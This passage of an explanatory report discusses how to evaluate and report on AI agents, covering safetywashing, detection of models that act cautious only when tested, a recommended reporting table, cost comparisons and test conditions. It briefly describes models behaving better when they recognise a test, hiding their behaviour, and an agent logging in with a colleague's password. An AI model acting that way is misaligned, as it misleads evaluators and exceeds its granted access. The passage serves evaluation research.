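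This study included no capability benchmarks, so it can't test the safetywashing claim directly. BenchMIRT included them, but it analysed models' answers to questions, not agents' actions during a task. Together, the two studies only partly answer the objection. Safety benchmarks contain information that reasoning scores lack, but much of it may concern how readily a model refuses. A model could score well on refusals and still log in with a colleague's password. The decline in GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is more direct evidence that capability scores miss something important.

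Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models to be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones. This method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that is equally cautious throughout may not show such a pattern, so auditors would need its earlier results for comparison. A model that hid its behaviour without being told to might also be harder to catch.

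### What to report besides capability

A report that helps a firm decide how to use an agent would need at least the following, alongside the capability profile:

| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success rates over repeated runs, and the share of tasks that the agent completes every time |
| Changed conditions | Results after rewording, tool failures and changes in data formats |
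| Confidence | Whether the agent is less confident on the tasks it fails |
| Decisions | How often it acts, asks, refuses, stops, confirms and recovers when it should |
| Failures | The frequency and severity of each kind, with logs that auditors can inspect |
| Cost | Money, time and tokens per task, including failed attempts |
| Test conditions | Model version, date, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and access to the internet |

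Cost can reverse a choice based on success rates. On a data-analysis benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 30% of tasks and o4-mini 27%, at about a fifth of the cost. Let each o4-mini attempt cost 1 unit, each GPT-5 attempt cost 5, and each failed task cost the firm *F* units. The expected costs per task are then

o4-mini: 1 + 0.73*F*

GPT-5: 5 + 0.70*F*

GPT-5 is the better buy only if a failure costs more than about 133 units. Both models are old, but the same calculation works for any pair. It assumes the two models' failures are equally harmful. A firm can check this only if the report describes the failures. Prices change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so token counts help readers update the figures.

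A score can depend on test conditions, such as whether the agent makes several attempts and keeps the best. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe an agent built on GPT-5 whose score on the desktop test OSWorld rose from 65.6% to 69.9% when it had ten attempts instead of one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, so the report should give the date of each test.

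The more freedom an agent has, the better its results need to be. An inconsistent agent mostly wastes time if a programmer reviews every change before it takes effect, but if an agent issues refunds with nobody checking, each error reaches a customer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a trial to real work.
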